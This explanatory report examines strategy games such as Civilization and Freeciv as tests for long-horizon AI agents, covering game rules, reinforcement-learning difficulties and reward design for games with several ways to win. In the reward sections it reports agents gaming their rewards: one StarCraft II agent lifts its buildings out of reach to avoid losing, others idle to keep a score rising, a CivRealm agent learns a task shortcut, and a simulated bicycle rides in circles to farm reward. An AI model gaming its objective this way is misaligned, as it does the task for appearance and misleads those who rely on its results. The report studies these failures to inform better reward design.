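# Strategy video games as tests for long-horizon, multi-goal AI agents

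## What are these games, and how does an AI agent play one?

Civilization is a series of turn-based strategy video games in which each player leads a people from its first settlement towards the space age. Sid Meier developed the first game, which came out in 1991, and the seventh came out in 2025. Players call this genre of empire-building games "4X", short for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. A full game runs for hundreds of turns and takes a person several hours to several days. The player manages an economy, a research programme, foreign relations and an army, and can win in several quite different ways.

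Because of those features, AI researchers use the games to test agents, which are programs that choose a long series of actions in pursuit of a goal. An early decision may take a couple of hundred turns to show its full effect, and the different routes to victory compete for the same money and labour throughout the game.

### One game, from the first settlers to the last turn

A game begins with a handful of units on a map that is almost entirely hidden. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose *CivRealm* software connects AI agents to the free Civilization-like game Freeciv, describe one standard opening with two Settlers, two Workers and an Explorer. The map is a grid of tiles that differ in terrain and in how much food, production and trade they yield. The first move is already a choice between short-term and long-term gain. A Settler that founds a city where it stands brings in resources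 early, while one that walks on until the Explorer finds richer land loses several turns but may bring in far more over the rest of the game.

A city's inhabitants work the tiles around it. Food makes the population grow, and production goes into whatever the player has ordered, whether another Settler, a unit of soldiers or a building. Workers improve the land with irrigation, mines and roads. The player chooses which technology to research next, and new technologies unlock further technologies, buildings and units. Freeciv has 87 technologies, 68 types of building and 52 types of unit. The player also picks a form of government and divides the state's income between tax, science and luxury. The three rates must add up to 100 per cent, so faster research leaves less for the treasury or for keeping citizens content.

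In a solo game of Civilization VI, the human and computer players take turns, while in a Freeciv game with several people, everyone gives orders at the same time. According to the Freeciv server guide, once every human player has finished, cities grow, research advances and damaged units heal in a single update.

As players explore, they eventually meet rival civilizations and have to deal with them. According to the manual from 2K Games, the publisher of Civilization VI, two civilizations can trade resources, open their borders to each other's units, pay for joint research or sign a defensive pact, and each of these deals lasts 30 turns. When someone attacks one member of a defensive pact, the other automatically enters the war. A player can also start a war by formally declaring it, attacking a unit or crossing a closed border. Neither side can offer peace for the first 10 turns, so a player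 who declares war carelessly is stuck in it for at least that long. A peace treaty then prevents the same two players from going to war again for another 10 turns.

The last part of the game is usually a race. To win Civilization VI through space exploration, a player must research Rocketry, build a spaceport, launch a satellite, land a person on the Moon, and then build three modules for a Mars colony, which require three more technologies. Each stage uses production that could have gone into defence. Rivals may be pursuing different goals, and the manual warns that a player about to capture the last enemy capital can lose when that enemy's spaceship departs.

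### The ways to win

A victory condition is a goal that ends the game with a win for the first player to reach it. Civilization Wiki's *Victory (Civ5)* lists five for Civilization V. Civilization VI also began with five, and according to Civilization Wiki's *Victory (Civ6)*, the Gathering Storm expansion added diplomacy as a sixth. Freeciv Wiki's *Freeciv Manual* lists three in the basic rules, and the Freeciv server adds an allied victory.

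| Route | Civilization V | Civilization VI | Freeciv (basic rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Hold every original capital, including one's own (Brave New World expansion) | Capture every rival capital and keep one's own | Destroy every rival's last city and unit |
| Science | Build and launch a spaceship | Launch a satellite, land on the Moon, settle Mars (base game) | Get the first spacecraft to Alpha Centauri |
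| Culture | Become "Influential" with every rival through tourism (Brave New World) | Attract more visiting tourists than any rival has domestic ones | None |
| Diplomacy | Win a vote of civilizations and city-states | Collect enough diplomatic victory points (Gathering Storm) | None |
| Religion | None | Make one's own religion predominant in every civilization | None |
| Time limit | Have the highest score | Have the highest score | Have the highest score |
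| Alliance | None | None | Survive with only allies left |

The expansions change the victory conditions. Before Brave New World, a Civilization V player won a cultural victory by completing five sets of social policies and then a final project, without having to influence anybody. Conquest was also easier, because the last player still holding their own original capital won, no matter who had captured the other capitals or held them at the end. A report that an agent "won by culture" in Civilization V is hard to interpret without knowing which version the agent played.

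### Score and victory

All three games also keep a running in-game score for each player. Civilization V's score counts gold, resources, territory, cities, population, social policies, technologies and wonders (great buildings that only one player can own), and wonders contribute the most. Freeciv's score includes population, technologies, wonders, culture, and units built and killed.

The score decides the winner only when time runs out. In Civilization V at standard speed, that happens on turn 500. In Civilization VI, it happens in the year 2050 or, as Civilopedia's *Score Victory* notes, on a turn that the player sets beforehand. Until then, a player can lead on score for 300 turns and still lose to a smaller rival who finishes a spaceship. A high score often goes with a strong position, since large populations and advanced technology help with most routes to victory. But under the older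 culture rules of Civilization V, each city that a player founded or annexed added points while also increasing the culture needed for the next social policy, which slowed a culture victory.

Scores are also hard to compare between games. In Civilization VI, map size affects how many points cities, land and population are worth, the difficulty level affects the value of every point, and an early victory multiplies the total. A player who captures a city also takes over the points for its wonders. Researchers often report the terminal score, which is the score when the game ends. It is easiest to interpret when every agent has played the same map at the same difficulty.

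### Freeciv, Unciv and the value of open code

Civilization V and VI are commercial products, and outsiders cannot freely alter or redistribute their code. Freeciv, which volunteers first released in 1996, and Unciv are both free software. *Digital Player* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Unciv as an open-source homage to Civilization with millions of active players. Unciv has 80 technologies and 126 types of unit, and players can win by science, diplomacy or conquest, among other ways.

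Unciv's code is open, so researchers can modify the game. Its computer opponents follow hand-written rules, which Wang and colleagues separated from the game engine. On a computer-controlled civilization's turn, the engine now sends a request to an outside program and carries out the orders it returns. The team added switches that leave some decisions to the original rules, so a researcher can test an agent on diplomacy alone while the rules handle production and war. They also extracted a simulator from the engine, which an agent could use to try out a move before making it.

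Researchers can also change the rules. Freeciv's rules are split between its code, replaceable rulesets and server options. Freeciv forum contributor cazfi explains in *Different Rulesets* that the "victories" server setting turns the spacecraft and allied victories on or off. Altered rules help researchers check whether an agent is working out its situation or relying on memorised advice about the ordinary game.

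Commercial games also have advantages. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) built *CivBench*, a benchmark (standard test), on Civilization VI partly because the game has richer and better documented mechanics. It is unrelated to the Civilization V benchmark of the same name. Anyone who wants to run new games must own a copy of Civilization VI. Good documentation also has a drawback, because a language model may have been trained on strategy guides for the game.

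### Observations, actions and rewards

Most terms for describing agents come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. An *observation* is the information an agent receives at one moment. In CivRealm, it includes a map that marks each tile as never explored, explored but now out of sight, or currently in view. An *action* is a single order. CivRealm writes it as a type, a number and a command, so moving unit 121 one step north is written (unit, 121, move north). Units in CivRealm can target only their own tile and its eight neighbours, so crossing a continent takes many separate actions. In one turn, a player gives many orders across all their units and cities.

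An *episode* is one complete run, here usually a game from the first turn to victory, defeat or the time limit. The *horizon* of a decision is the number of turns or decisions between it and the outcome that shows whether it was good. If a player founds a city on turn 20 and that city builds the decisive part of a spaceship on turn 280, the horizon is 260 turns.

A *policy* is how an agent chooses actions based on its observations. It can be as simple as "if an enemy approaches an undefended city, build a defender", but a trained agent's policy is usually stored in the numerical settings of a neural network. The *reward* is the number that a learning agent tries to increase, and the researcher chooses how to calculate it. It might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, or it might be the change in the in-game score each turn. Agents trained on these two rewards can learn to play quite differently.

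*Partial observability* means that the agent never sees the whole state of the game. A Freeciv player can see the health and attack strength of a rival's visible unit but not its remaining moves, and cannot see an army gathering beyond the explored map. Players can learn more by scouting or by persuading another civilization to share what its units see.

In a *general-sum game*, one player's gain need not be another's loss. In Civilization VI, for example, joint research speeds up both partners. Freeciv's default settings even let players win together if everyone left in the game belongs to one alliance, as the forum contributor Alien Valkyrie explains in *World Peace Victory Scenario*. Civilization VI has a single winner, so cooperation there is more fragile. Two players can both improve their chances at the expense of a third, but eventually each has a reason to turn on the other.

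### Two kinds of agent, and their opponents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning typically starts by playing more or less at random. Over many episodes, training adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent receives the game state as arrays of numbers, which generally must stay the same size even as empires grow. CivRealm handles this by reserving a fixed number of places for units and cities, dropping any excess and masking empty places.

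A language-model agent uses a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. The model reads a written description of the game and replies with an order, and it can attempt a full game without having practised. The agent's goal comes from written instructions, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is built into its reward. The two types overlap because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. For these tests, the important difference is whether the agent learned this particular game by playing it.

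A language model cannot operate a game without a *harness*, the software that controls what information the model receives, which actions it can take and what it retains from earlier turns. CivRealm's text interface, for instance, briefly summarizes the player's forces and visible enemies, then describes each unit's surroundings and lists its available actions. The harness of the Civilization VI CivBench instead gives the model 76 tools and reports most of the game's state only when the model requests it. The same model might well play better with one harness than with another, so a result measures the model and harness together.

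The usual opponent is the *built-in AI*, a rule-based player that ships with the game or with a community modification of it and does not use a language model. Civilization VI has eight difficulty levels, from Settler to Deity. At the fourth, Prince, no player receives special bonuses. At higher levels, the computer players get increasing bonuses to production and other yields, combat strength and technology, and sometimes start with extra units. They also play more aggressively, but much of the added difficulty comes from the bonuses. In Unciv, the difficulty levels change only numerical bonuses like these.

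### What makes a game usable as a test

A test needs rules that are the same for every agent, a measurable result and a reproducible starting position. Empire-building games meet the first two requirements fairly easily. The engine rejects illegal moves, determines the winner and computes the score without a human judge, and the built-in AI provides a standard set of opponents.

Repeatable starts take more care, because these games normally generate a new map each time, and a start beside rivers and fertile plains is much better than one in a desert. Researchers therefore fix the *seeds*, the numbers from which the game generates its map and chance events, or load every agent into the same saved game. Andrews and colleagues do this for each scenario of the Civilization VI CivBench, and they note that a faithful repeat also needs the same game version, expansions, model settings and written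 instructions. Even then, two games can diverge. If one agent sends its first scout east and another sends it west, they meet different rivals at different times. By turn 100 they may be playing under very different conditions, so a single win or loss is weak evidence about an agent.

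## Why do agents that learn by trial and error struggle with these games?

A reinforcement-learning agent must learn from its own games which orders were good. This works best when similar positions recur and good moves soon earn a reward. Empire-building games offer little of either. Qi and colleagues, who built CivRealm, and researchers working on similar games describe several separate difficulties. Some have known remedies, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

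### Positions and choices multiply as the empire grows

The *state* of a game is everything that is true of it at one moment, and the *action space* is the set of orders the player could give. Qi and colleagues estimate that during a game of Freeciv, the number of possible states grows from about 10^15 to 10^650, and the number of ways to play a single turn from about 10^4 to 10^166.

The lower figures describe turn 5, when a player has only the five starting units. By then, a Settler could be standing on any of 121 tiles or could have founded a city on any of 81. Each new city has at least 5 things it could be building and 24 ways to assign its inhabitants to work, so the two Settlers account for about 5 × 10^7 combinations. The Workers have 66,066 combinations and the Explorer has 961. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 3 × 10^15 possible states. Qi and colleagues give 19,800 combinations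 of actions. The options they list for the five units multiply to 108,900, but both numbers are far smaller than those for later in the game.

The upper figures assume an empire of 100 units and 50 cities. If each unit could be on any of 1,000 tiles, the units alone have 1,000^100, or 10^300, arrangements. The choice of city sites multiplies this by 10^50. Each city can have any combination of 20 improvements, which gives about a million possibilities per city and 10^300 for all 50. Ten possible actions per unit and 20 per city give about 10^166 combinations of actions.

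The action count excludes research, taxes and diplomacy, and the state count excludes technologies, treasuries, damage to units and everything that belongs to rivals. The state count also covers only a single moment, and Qi and colleagues note that tracking work that takes several turns would make the exponent several times larger. However, 100 units and 50 cities is a very large empire, and a sensible player would never reach most of the positions counted.

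Other teams have also estimated how many ways a player can play a single turn. Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, counted about 10^21 for a player with 18 units and 15 options for each. McInroe (2025), in *Terra Nova*, an environment modelled on Civilization V, gives about 10^745, from combining some 450 smaller choices. In Tribes, an open version of the mobile game Polytopia, the average rises from 10^7 early in the game to 10^23 near the end, according to *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021). Each team counted different things, so these figures can't be used to rank the games by difficulty.

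How much these numbers grow within one game matters more to a learner than how large they are. An agent will almost never see the same late position twice, so it has to generalize from positions that are only roughly alike. It also has to play the opening and middle of the game before it can practise the end, and a weak agent may never reach the end with a working empire. What it learned while commanding five units may not help much when it commands 100.

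### One order takes several choices

Agents split the choice among 10^166 options into smaller choices. The CivRealm learner gives one order at a time and chooses each order in stages. It first picks a category, such as units, cities or government, or decides to end the turn. It then picks a particular unit or city, and finally what that unit or city should do. Each stage has a manageable number of options.

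This creates two new problems. First, when an order turns out badly, the training algorithm has to identify which stage caused the mistake. The agent may have picked the right unit but the wrong command, or picked a unit when it should have picked a city. Second, one enormous choice becomes a long chain of small ones. A player with 100 units and 50 cities may give 150 orders or more in a turn, so the reward at the end of the game is many more steps away.

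Branavan and colleagues reduced the number of choices in another way, by assuming that the best order for each unit or city did not depend on the orders given to the others. Their program used one function to rate the options for all of them. With 18 units and 15 options each, it had to compare only 270 options instead of 10^21 combinations. But a program that rates each unit's move separately has trouble finding plans that depend on coordination, such as an attack that succeeds only when two units arrive together.

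### Hidden information

Two situations can look identical to a player but call for different moves. If a rival's army is waiting behind unexplored hills, the nearest city needs a defender; otherwise, it should build a library. An agent that reacts only to what it currently sees has to treat both cases alike, so training settles on whichever choice does better on average.

Memory helps because a unit the agent saw three turns ago is probably still nearby. The CivRealm network therefore carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step. The agent has to infer other facts. In Terra Nova, McInroe explains, a player can work out that somebody has discovered a technology but cannot see who.

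A player can also scout, but scouting rarely brings an immediate reward. Qi and colleagues list exploration among the important actions that bring none. The agent therefore has little incentive to gather the information its later decisions depend on.

### Rewards that come hundreds of turns late

Some actions in these games bring benefits much sooner than others. In McInroe's examples, improving a tile helps at once, a building may take 20 turns to finish, and the benefits of a good city site may not appear for hundreds of turns. The problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later result is called *credit assignment*.

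Most reinforcement-learning methods make distant rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1, once for every step between the action and the reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these discounted rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite and reduces the noise from distant events, but in a long game it can make an eventual victory count for almost nothing.

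Suppose a win is worth 1 and is 300 turns away, with a discount factor of 0.99 per turn. At the start of the game, the win is worth 0.99^300, or about 0.05, which is small but still usable. CivRealm, however, counts every order as a step, including the order to end the turn. If a player makes ten decisions a turn and the discount applies to each, the win is 3,000 steps away and worth 0.99^3000, or about 10^-13.

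| Discount factor | Decisions per turn | Steps to a win 300 turns away | Value of the win now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per turn | Any number | 300 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 per decision | 10 | 3,000 | 8 × 10^-14 |
| 0.999 per decision | 10 | 3,000 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 per decision | 150 | 45,000 | 3 × 10^-20 |

In the second row, one point of reward five turns from now is worth 0.6, over seven trillion times as much as the win. If the agent also receives small rewards for population or soldiers, those rewards will determine what it learns. Even with no other rewards, a signal of 10^-13 is too small to detect amid the random variation between games. The agent has no practical way to learn that a city it founded on turn 20 helped it win on turn 320.

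Moving the discount factor closer to 1 fixes the problem in this example, as the third row shows. But a larger empire requires more decisions per turn, so a factor that suits the opening makes the agent short-sighted later. A researcher can avoid this by discounting only when a turn ends, or by not discounting at all. Without discounting, every decision in a won game, including the blunders, receives the same credit for the victory, so the agent needs a very large number of games to tell good decisions from bad ones.

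CivRealm also delays rewards until the end of a turn, even when an order given much earlier in the turn earned them. Qi and colleagues warn that this may mislead an agent into favouring the order that ends the turn.

### Opponents who change

The value of a move depends on how the other players respond. Leaving a border city undefended is fine if the neighbour is peaceful but disastrous if it is aggressive. If the neighbour is also learning, its behaviour can change, so what the agent learned from earlier games may no longer be true.

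Amato and Shani (2010) explain in *High-level Reinforcement Learning in Strategy Games* that Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the best policy when opponents change their play. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and corrects it after every try. The guarantee holds if it tries every action in every state often enough and the world keeps behaving in the same way. Opponents who change their play break the second condition, though Q-learning may still work.

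Researchers often avoid the problem by training against the built-in AI, whose rules stay fixed. The agent then learns the best response to those rules, which may work poorly against other opponents. In Freeciv, the set of players can still change during a game, because conquest removes players and revolts can create new ones. The agent may also struggle to tell what a rival is trying to achieve, since a player pursuing a space victory and one pursuing conquest may look much alike on turn 50. Having several ways to win also makes it hard to define a reward for the agent, as the next section discusses.

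### Few games to learn from

According to Qi and colleagues, people learn to play Civilization reasonably well within about 23 hours, or at most four full games. The figure comes from the Civilization VI page of HowLongToBeat, where players report how long they took to finish a game. The site doesn't measure how well they play, so the number is a rough guide at best. People also start with a great deal of knowledge, so a new player already expects rivers to water crops and walls to stop armies.

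An agent without that knowledge needs far more games. Suppose, for example, that founding the first city beside a river raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. An agent that saw only wins and losses would need about 20,000 games with the river and 20,000 without it to detect that difference with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). A game contains thousands of such decisions. Learning algorithms need fewer games than this calculation suggests, because they learn from many decisions at once and apply what they learn to similar positions, but they still need many.

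These games also run slowly. Branavan and colleagues' program took three hours to play 100 turns on a desktop computer because it simulated many possible futures before each move.

### Early learners played a smaller game

Wender and Watson (2008), the first researchers to apply reinforcement learning to Civilization IV, dealt with these difficulties by limiting the agent to a small part of the game. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for City Site Selection in the Turn-Based Strategy Game*, Q-learning decided only where to found cities, and the built-in AI did everything else. The reward was the gain in score per turn between one city's founding and the next. In games cut off after 50 turns, the agent had time to found about two cities. The map had some 300 possible sites, so placing two cities gave about 90,000 states.

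Wender and Watson's agent needed more than 2,000 games to overtake the built-in AI's average score, all played on the same map from the same starting position. It learned values for particular coordinates, so it would have had to start from nothing on a new map. Its discount factor was 0.1 per city, so it gave little weight to anything beyond the next city it founded.

Amato and Shani put the agent in charge of strategy instead. Civilization IV's computer leaders have different personalities, and every ten turns the agent chose which of four leaders, including Genghis Khan and Gandhi, should run the empire. This reduced a whole game to at most 46 decisions. The agent saw only how it compared with its rival in population, land and military power, and how much land was still free. Each of these four facts had three possible values, which made 81 states.

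With the problem this small, 50 to 100 training games were enough for a measurable gain. The best learner, which also built a model of how the game responded to its choices, won significantly more often than the fixed personality in both pairings that Amato and Shani tested. Part of the gain came from switching itself, since Gandhi's fixed personality beat Genghis Khan in 73.1 per cent of games and switching personalities at random raised that to 77.6 per cent. The built-in AI still made all the detailed decisions, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn when to change strategy if another program can carry out the strategy competently.

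Branavan and colleagues tried to give a program some of the knowledge that human players bring by having it read the official manual for Civilization II. The program, first described in 2011 and more fully in 2012, played the game using the Freeciv engine. Before each turn it ran 500 simulated continuations, or *roll-outs*, of 20 turns each. Full games were too long to simulate, so it judged each roll-out by the ratio of its own score to its opponent's. A neural network learned from the results which orders led to good scores. It also learned to pick out the sentence in the manual that best fitted the current situation, and to tell which words in that sentence described an action and which described the state of the game. The manual was not labelled, so the network learned all of this using only the score as feedback.

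In two-player games on a small map, the program won 65.4 per cent of full games against the built-in AI, while the best version without the manual won 31.5 per cent. The win rates in the 2011 papers were higher, but Branavan and colleagues later found that a bug had crashed the game more often when their program was losing.

They also tested whether the meaning of the text mattered, by giving the program a manual with its words in random order. The program won 53.7 per cent of games within the first 100 turns with the real manual, 40.3 per cent with the scrambled one and 26.1 per cent with none. So about half of the improvement depended on the order of the words. The rest could have come from the larger network, or from the information that relevant words still provide when scrambled.

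The program got around the shortage of games by simulating play. Over 100 turns of the real game, it simulated a million turns in short runs called roll-outs, each starting from a saved copy of the game. Most players have no such copy, and this one included information hidden on the map. Each roll-out stopped after 20 turns, so the program could account for the benefit of a slow investment only if it affected the score by then.

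### CivRealm's attempt at the whole game

CivRealm lets a learning agent control nearly everything, from the tax rate to each Worker's next step. Several agents can join the same game and train against one another. Full-game maps have 4,000 tiles.

Qi and colleagues also built mini-games that isolate one skill, such as founding a city, winning a naval battle or trading technologies. They generated 10,000 versions of each type, with different terrain, resources or forces, and graded them as easy, normal or hard. The mini-games use the same observations and orders as the full game, so a researcher can train an agent on one and move it to the other.

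Qi and colleagues modelled their own learner's network on AlphaStar, the system that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. One part of the network processes the map, the lists of units and cities, and the general facts about each player, using a different type of layer for each, then combines the results with its memory of earlier steps. A second part chooses each order in the three stages described above, and a third estimates how much reward is still to come. They trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. They ran eight games in parallel, with episodes of 125 steps.

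For the mini-games, a new agent was trained for each task and difficulty level for over 40,000 steps, with three random seeds. The agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in CityTileWonder, where the player assigns a city's inhabitants to tiles to finish a wonder quickly. Most of the other tasks were harder. The agents did best when rewards were immediate and the plan was short, and had great difficulty when the reward came only after a long sequence of steps.

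In another task, SettlerBuildCity, the player must lead a Settler to good land and found a city there. Qi and colleagues report that the agent learned a *shortcut* at the hard level, a rule that succeeds in the training task without the skill the task is meant to teach. They do not describe the rule. A success rate from that level is therefore poor evidence that the agent could recognize a good site in a real game.

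The same kind of agent trained on the full game for over two million steps. Its score rose steadily, mainly because it learned to produce more and more units, each of which adds points immediately. Founding another city lowers the score at first because it reduces the population.

The unit-building strategy is short-sighted because it gives up the compounding growth that comes from founding cities. If every city can found another every 25 turns and there is enough land, one city becomes 16 after 100 turns, and each contributes research, trade and production. A player who spends those turns building soldiers has a larger army but only one city to support it. That player may well have the higher score for a while, and the agent is learning which actions to repeat during that time.

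The experiment does not isolate the cause of this result. Qi and colleagues present it as a limitation of current reinforcement learning, and they may be right. But a score that rewards units immediately would lead any agent toward this behavior, as would per-decision discounting or episodes of 125 steps, which cover only about 12 turns at ten decisions a turn. Two million steps is also a short training run for a game of this size.

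### Learning results since 2024

Training on a much larger scale can overcome several of these difficulties, at least in a simpler game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained to play Generals.io, in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only their own territory and the cells next to it. The agent played against itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

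The delayed reward nearly kept the agent from learning anything. In the standard game the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an agent moving at random almost never reached the enemy's. Straka and colleagues therefore started with bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart in five stages as the agent improved. They also wrote a simulator that can run over 40 million turns a second on one processor when the players move at random.

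So agents can learn by trial and error even when they face hidden information, a late reward and an improving opponent all at once, provided that games take little compute to run and the early ones are easy enough to win. But Generals.io lacks the other difficulties. A player makes one move per turn, the kinds of move stay the same throughout, and there is one rival and one way to win. Straka and colleagues left learning in the game's team and free-for-all modes to future work.

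Researchers have published few learning results for full empire-building games in the same period. Terra Nova, which has six players and four ways to win, was designed for such research, but McInroe introduced it without any trained agents. *SAGA* (2026) describes a language-model agent that analyses each finished game of Freeciv and revises its strategy for the next one.

In the most direct attempt, *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 120-turn games of Freeciv without discounting future rewards. Like Straka and colleagues, they made the early lessons shorter. The agent first practised from positions with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, before playing from the first turn. This shortens the wait for the reward while the agent is still weak, but it doesn't settle what the reward should measure.

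## How do several ways to win complicate the reward?

The first player to complete any victory condition wins the game, so partial progress on several of them does not add up to a win. For example, a player who has conquered half the world and built half a spaceship has not met either condition.

The rule comes down to a comparison of completion times. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the turns on which a player is due to complete each victory condition, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the same for every condition and every rival. The player wins if

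min(T₁, T₂, …) < min(U₁, U₂, …)

where "min" means the earliest turn in the list.

Suppose a player is due to win by science on turn 290 and by culture on turn 340, while a rival is due to win by diplomacy on turn 270. The player will lose by 20 turns. Speeding up the culture victory by 40 turns doesn't change the result, because turn 300 is still too late. Speeding up the science victory by 21 turns wins the game, and so does delaying the rival by 21. A player therefore has to commit to one path, because effort spread over slower paths usually doesn't change who wins, while watching every path a rival could take.

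Agents often neglect to check whether a rival is close to winning. Andrews and colleagues gave each model in the Civilization VI CivBench a playbook that recommends checking all six victory types every 20 turns. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5, checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 of their defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent didn't check during those turns. Checking might not have prevented those defeats, but without it the agent had little chance to respond.

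Having several ways to win also makes it harder to judge a position. Qi and colleagues point out that the value of a position depends on the player's strategy. An extra city helps a player pursuing science, but under the older culture rules of Civilization V it could slow down a player pursuing culture. A reward that gives a fixed number of points for each city will be wrong for one of these players.

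### Rewarding the win or the score

The simplest reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It matches the rules exactly. All victories count equally, and blocking a rival is worth as much as speeding up one's own plans if it changes the result. One drawback is the long delay described in the previous section. Another is that an untrained agent in a six-player game may lose every game for a long time, and it has nothing to learn from if every game earns 0.

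The in-game score gives much more frequent feedback, but it can rise without bringing any victory closer. It also doesn't reflect rivals' progress, so a player's score stays the same even when a rival is one turn from launching a spaceship. Maximizing the score is the right goal only if the game will reach its time limit. Liu and colleagues found many pairs of positions in which the higher-scoring one led to the worse outcome, which a later section examines. Score also predicts conquest better than it predicts other kinds of victory.

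In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) compared these two rewards by training agents to play the full game against the easiest built-in AI. One group received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other received the change in the game's own score at each step. Games still undecided after 30 minutes counted as ties. The researchers tried three network designs and ran 100 experiments for each method, with different training settings and 600 million training steps per experiment.

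None of the agents learned to win a game. The best agent trained on results learned to avoid losing by using the Terrans' ability to lift their buildings off the ground, moving them out of the enemy's reach until time ran out. Most of the agents trained on the score let their starting workers continue mining and built nothing.

The game's scoring helps explain this. The score is the sum of a player's unspent resources, completed upgrades, and surviving or unfinished units and buildings. Mining raises it. Spending resources on a soldier leaves it unchanged, because the soldier's value replaces the resources spent. Losing the soldier in battle lowers it, and destroying enemy units adds nothing. An agent that left its workers alone therefore earned a steady reward, while one that experimented with building often interrupted the mining. Building more workers would have brought in more resources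 later, so these agents also failed to find the best way to raise their score.

The only way to win StarCraft II is to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. A score can therefore mislead an agent even without competing victory conditions. But the experiment doesn't show that rewarding the result works better, because the agents rewarded that way never won either.

Agents did eventually win at *StarCraft II*, but the early ones described in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) learned relatively poorly from wins and losses against a stronger opponent, though they learned well against weak ones. Their score and win rate also sometimes diverged, especially at low difficulty. An agent trying to raise its score could miss its best opportunity to attack.

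### Adding up progress on every path

A researcher might instead measure progress towards each victory condition and add up the results. This seems better than the score because every point relates to a way of winning, but the sum rewards progress on every path even though the player needs to complete only one.

In a simple hypothetical game, there are four paths to victory, and a player divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Progress on each path is the square root of the share of effort it receives, and a player wins by reaching 1.0 on any path. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the first quarter of the effort takes a player halfway along a path and the second half of the path requires the other three quarters.

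| Shares of effort | Progress on the leading path | Sum of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.50 | 2.00 | No win |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.84 | 1.79 | No win |
| 91%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 0.95 | 1.47 | No win |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Win |

An even split never wins, but it earns the highest possible reward, twice as much as full commitment, which does win. The reward also falls at every step from the first row to the last, so an agent that improves its policy through small changes will move away from winning.

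Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If science counts ten times as much as each of the other paths, the agent earns the most reward by putting about 97 per cent of its effort into science. Its science progress then reaches 0.985, still short of victory. In this example, the agent puts all its effort into science only if the other three weights are zero, which means the researcher has chosen the path in advance.

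A large bonus for winning would make full commitment the best policy. With a bonus of 5, the last row is worth 6.0 and the first is still worth 2.0. But the agent gets the bonus only when it finishes a path, and the reward still falls until then, so the agent might never discover the bonus.

This result depends on diminishing returns. If progress equalled the share of effort, every split would add up to 1.0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. If returns increased, the sum would be highest when the agent put all its effort into one way to win. Real games mix these patterns, because early technologies take few resources, while a large empire can speed up everything that follows.

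### Counting only the best path

Rewarding only the path with the most progress fixes the problem in the example above. The even split now earns 0.5, full commitment earns 1.0, and every shift of effort towards the leading path raises the reward.

This reward still doesn't account for rivals' progress. Suppose a player is 10 turns from launching a spaceship and a rival is 5 turns from a culture victory. An attack would delay the rival by 10 turns and the spaceship by 3, so the player would win in 13 turns, before the rival could finish in 15. But the attack slows progress on the player's best path, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to keep building and would lose.

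A second path can also be valuable as a reserve. Suppose a player who puts everything into science has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Keeping culture available reduces the chance of a science victory to 55 per cent but gives the player a 50 per cent chance of winning by culture if science fails. The total chance of winning rises to 77.5 per cent. The reward for the best path doesn't count the reserve until it overtakes the leading path, which may be too late.

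Progress on different paths is also hard to compare. A player with 60 per cent of the technologies may be further from winning than one with 60 per cent of the tourists needed for a culture victory. The agent could follow whichever measure rises fastest at the start. Some of the best early moves, such as founding cities, don't advance any path immediately but help with nearly all of them later.

A researcher could correct some of this by subtracting the strongest rival's progress, although players often cannot see that progress. The ideal measure of a position would be the probability of winning from it, which accounts for every path to victory and every rival. Nobody knows that probability exactly, so a researcher needs a way to use a rough estimate without making the estimate the agent's goal.

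### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning the reward each time it came round. An empire-building agent that earned a reward for capturing a city, with no penalty for losing one, could similarly earn more reward by losing and recapturing the same city.

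Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The researcher first chooses a *potential*, Φ(s), which is a number for each position s. It could be an estimate of the chance of winning. When the game moves from position s to position s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains when its position improves and loses when it gets worse. Riding in a circle no longer pays, because the penalty for moving away cancels the reward for moving closer.

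The same cancellation occurs over a whole game. If the game passes through positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last remain. If the researcher sets the potential at the end of the game to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. The total is therefore the same for every policy and cannot change which policy is best.

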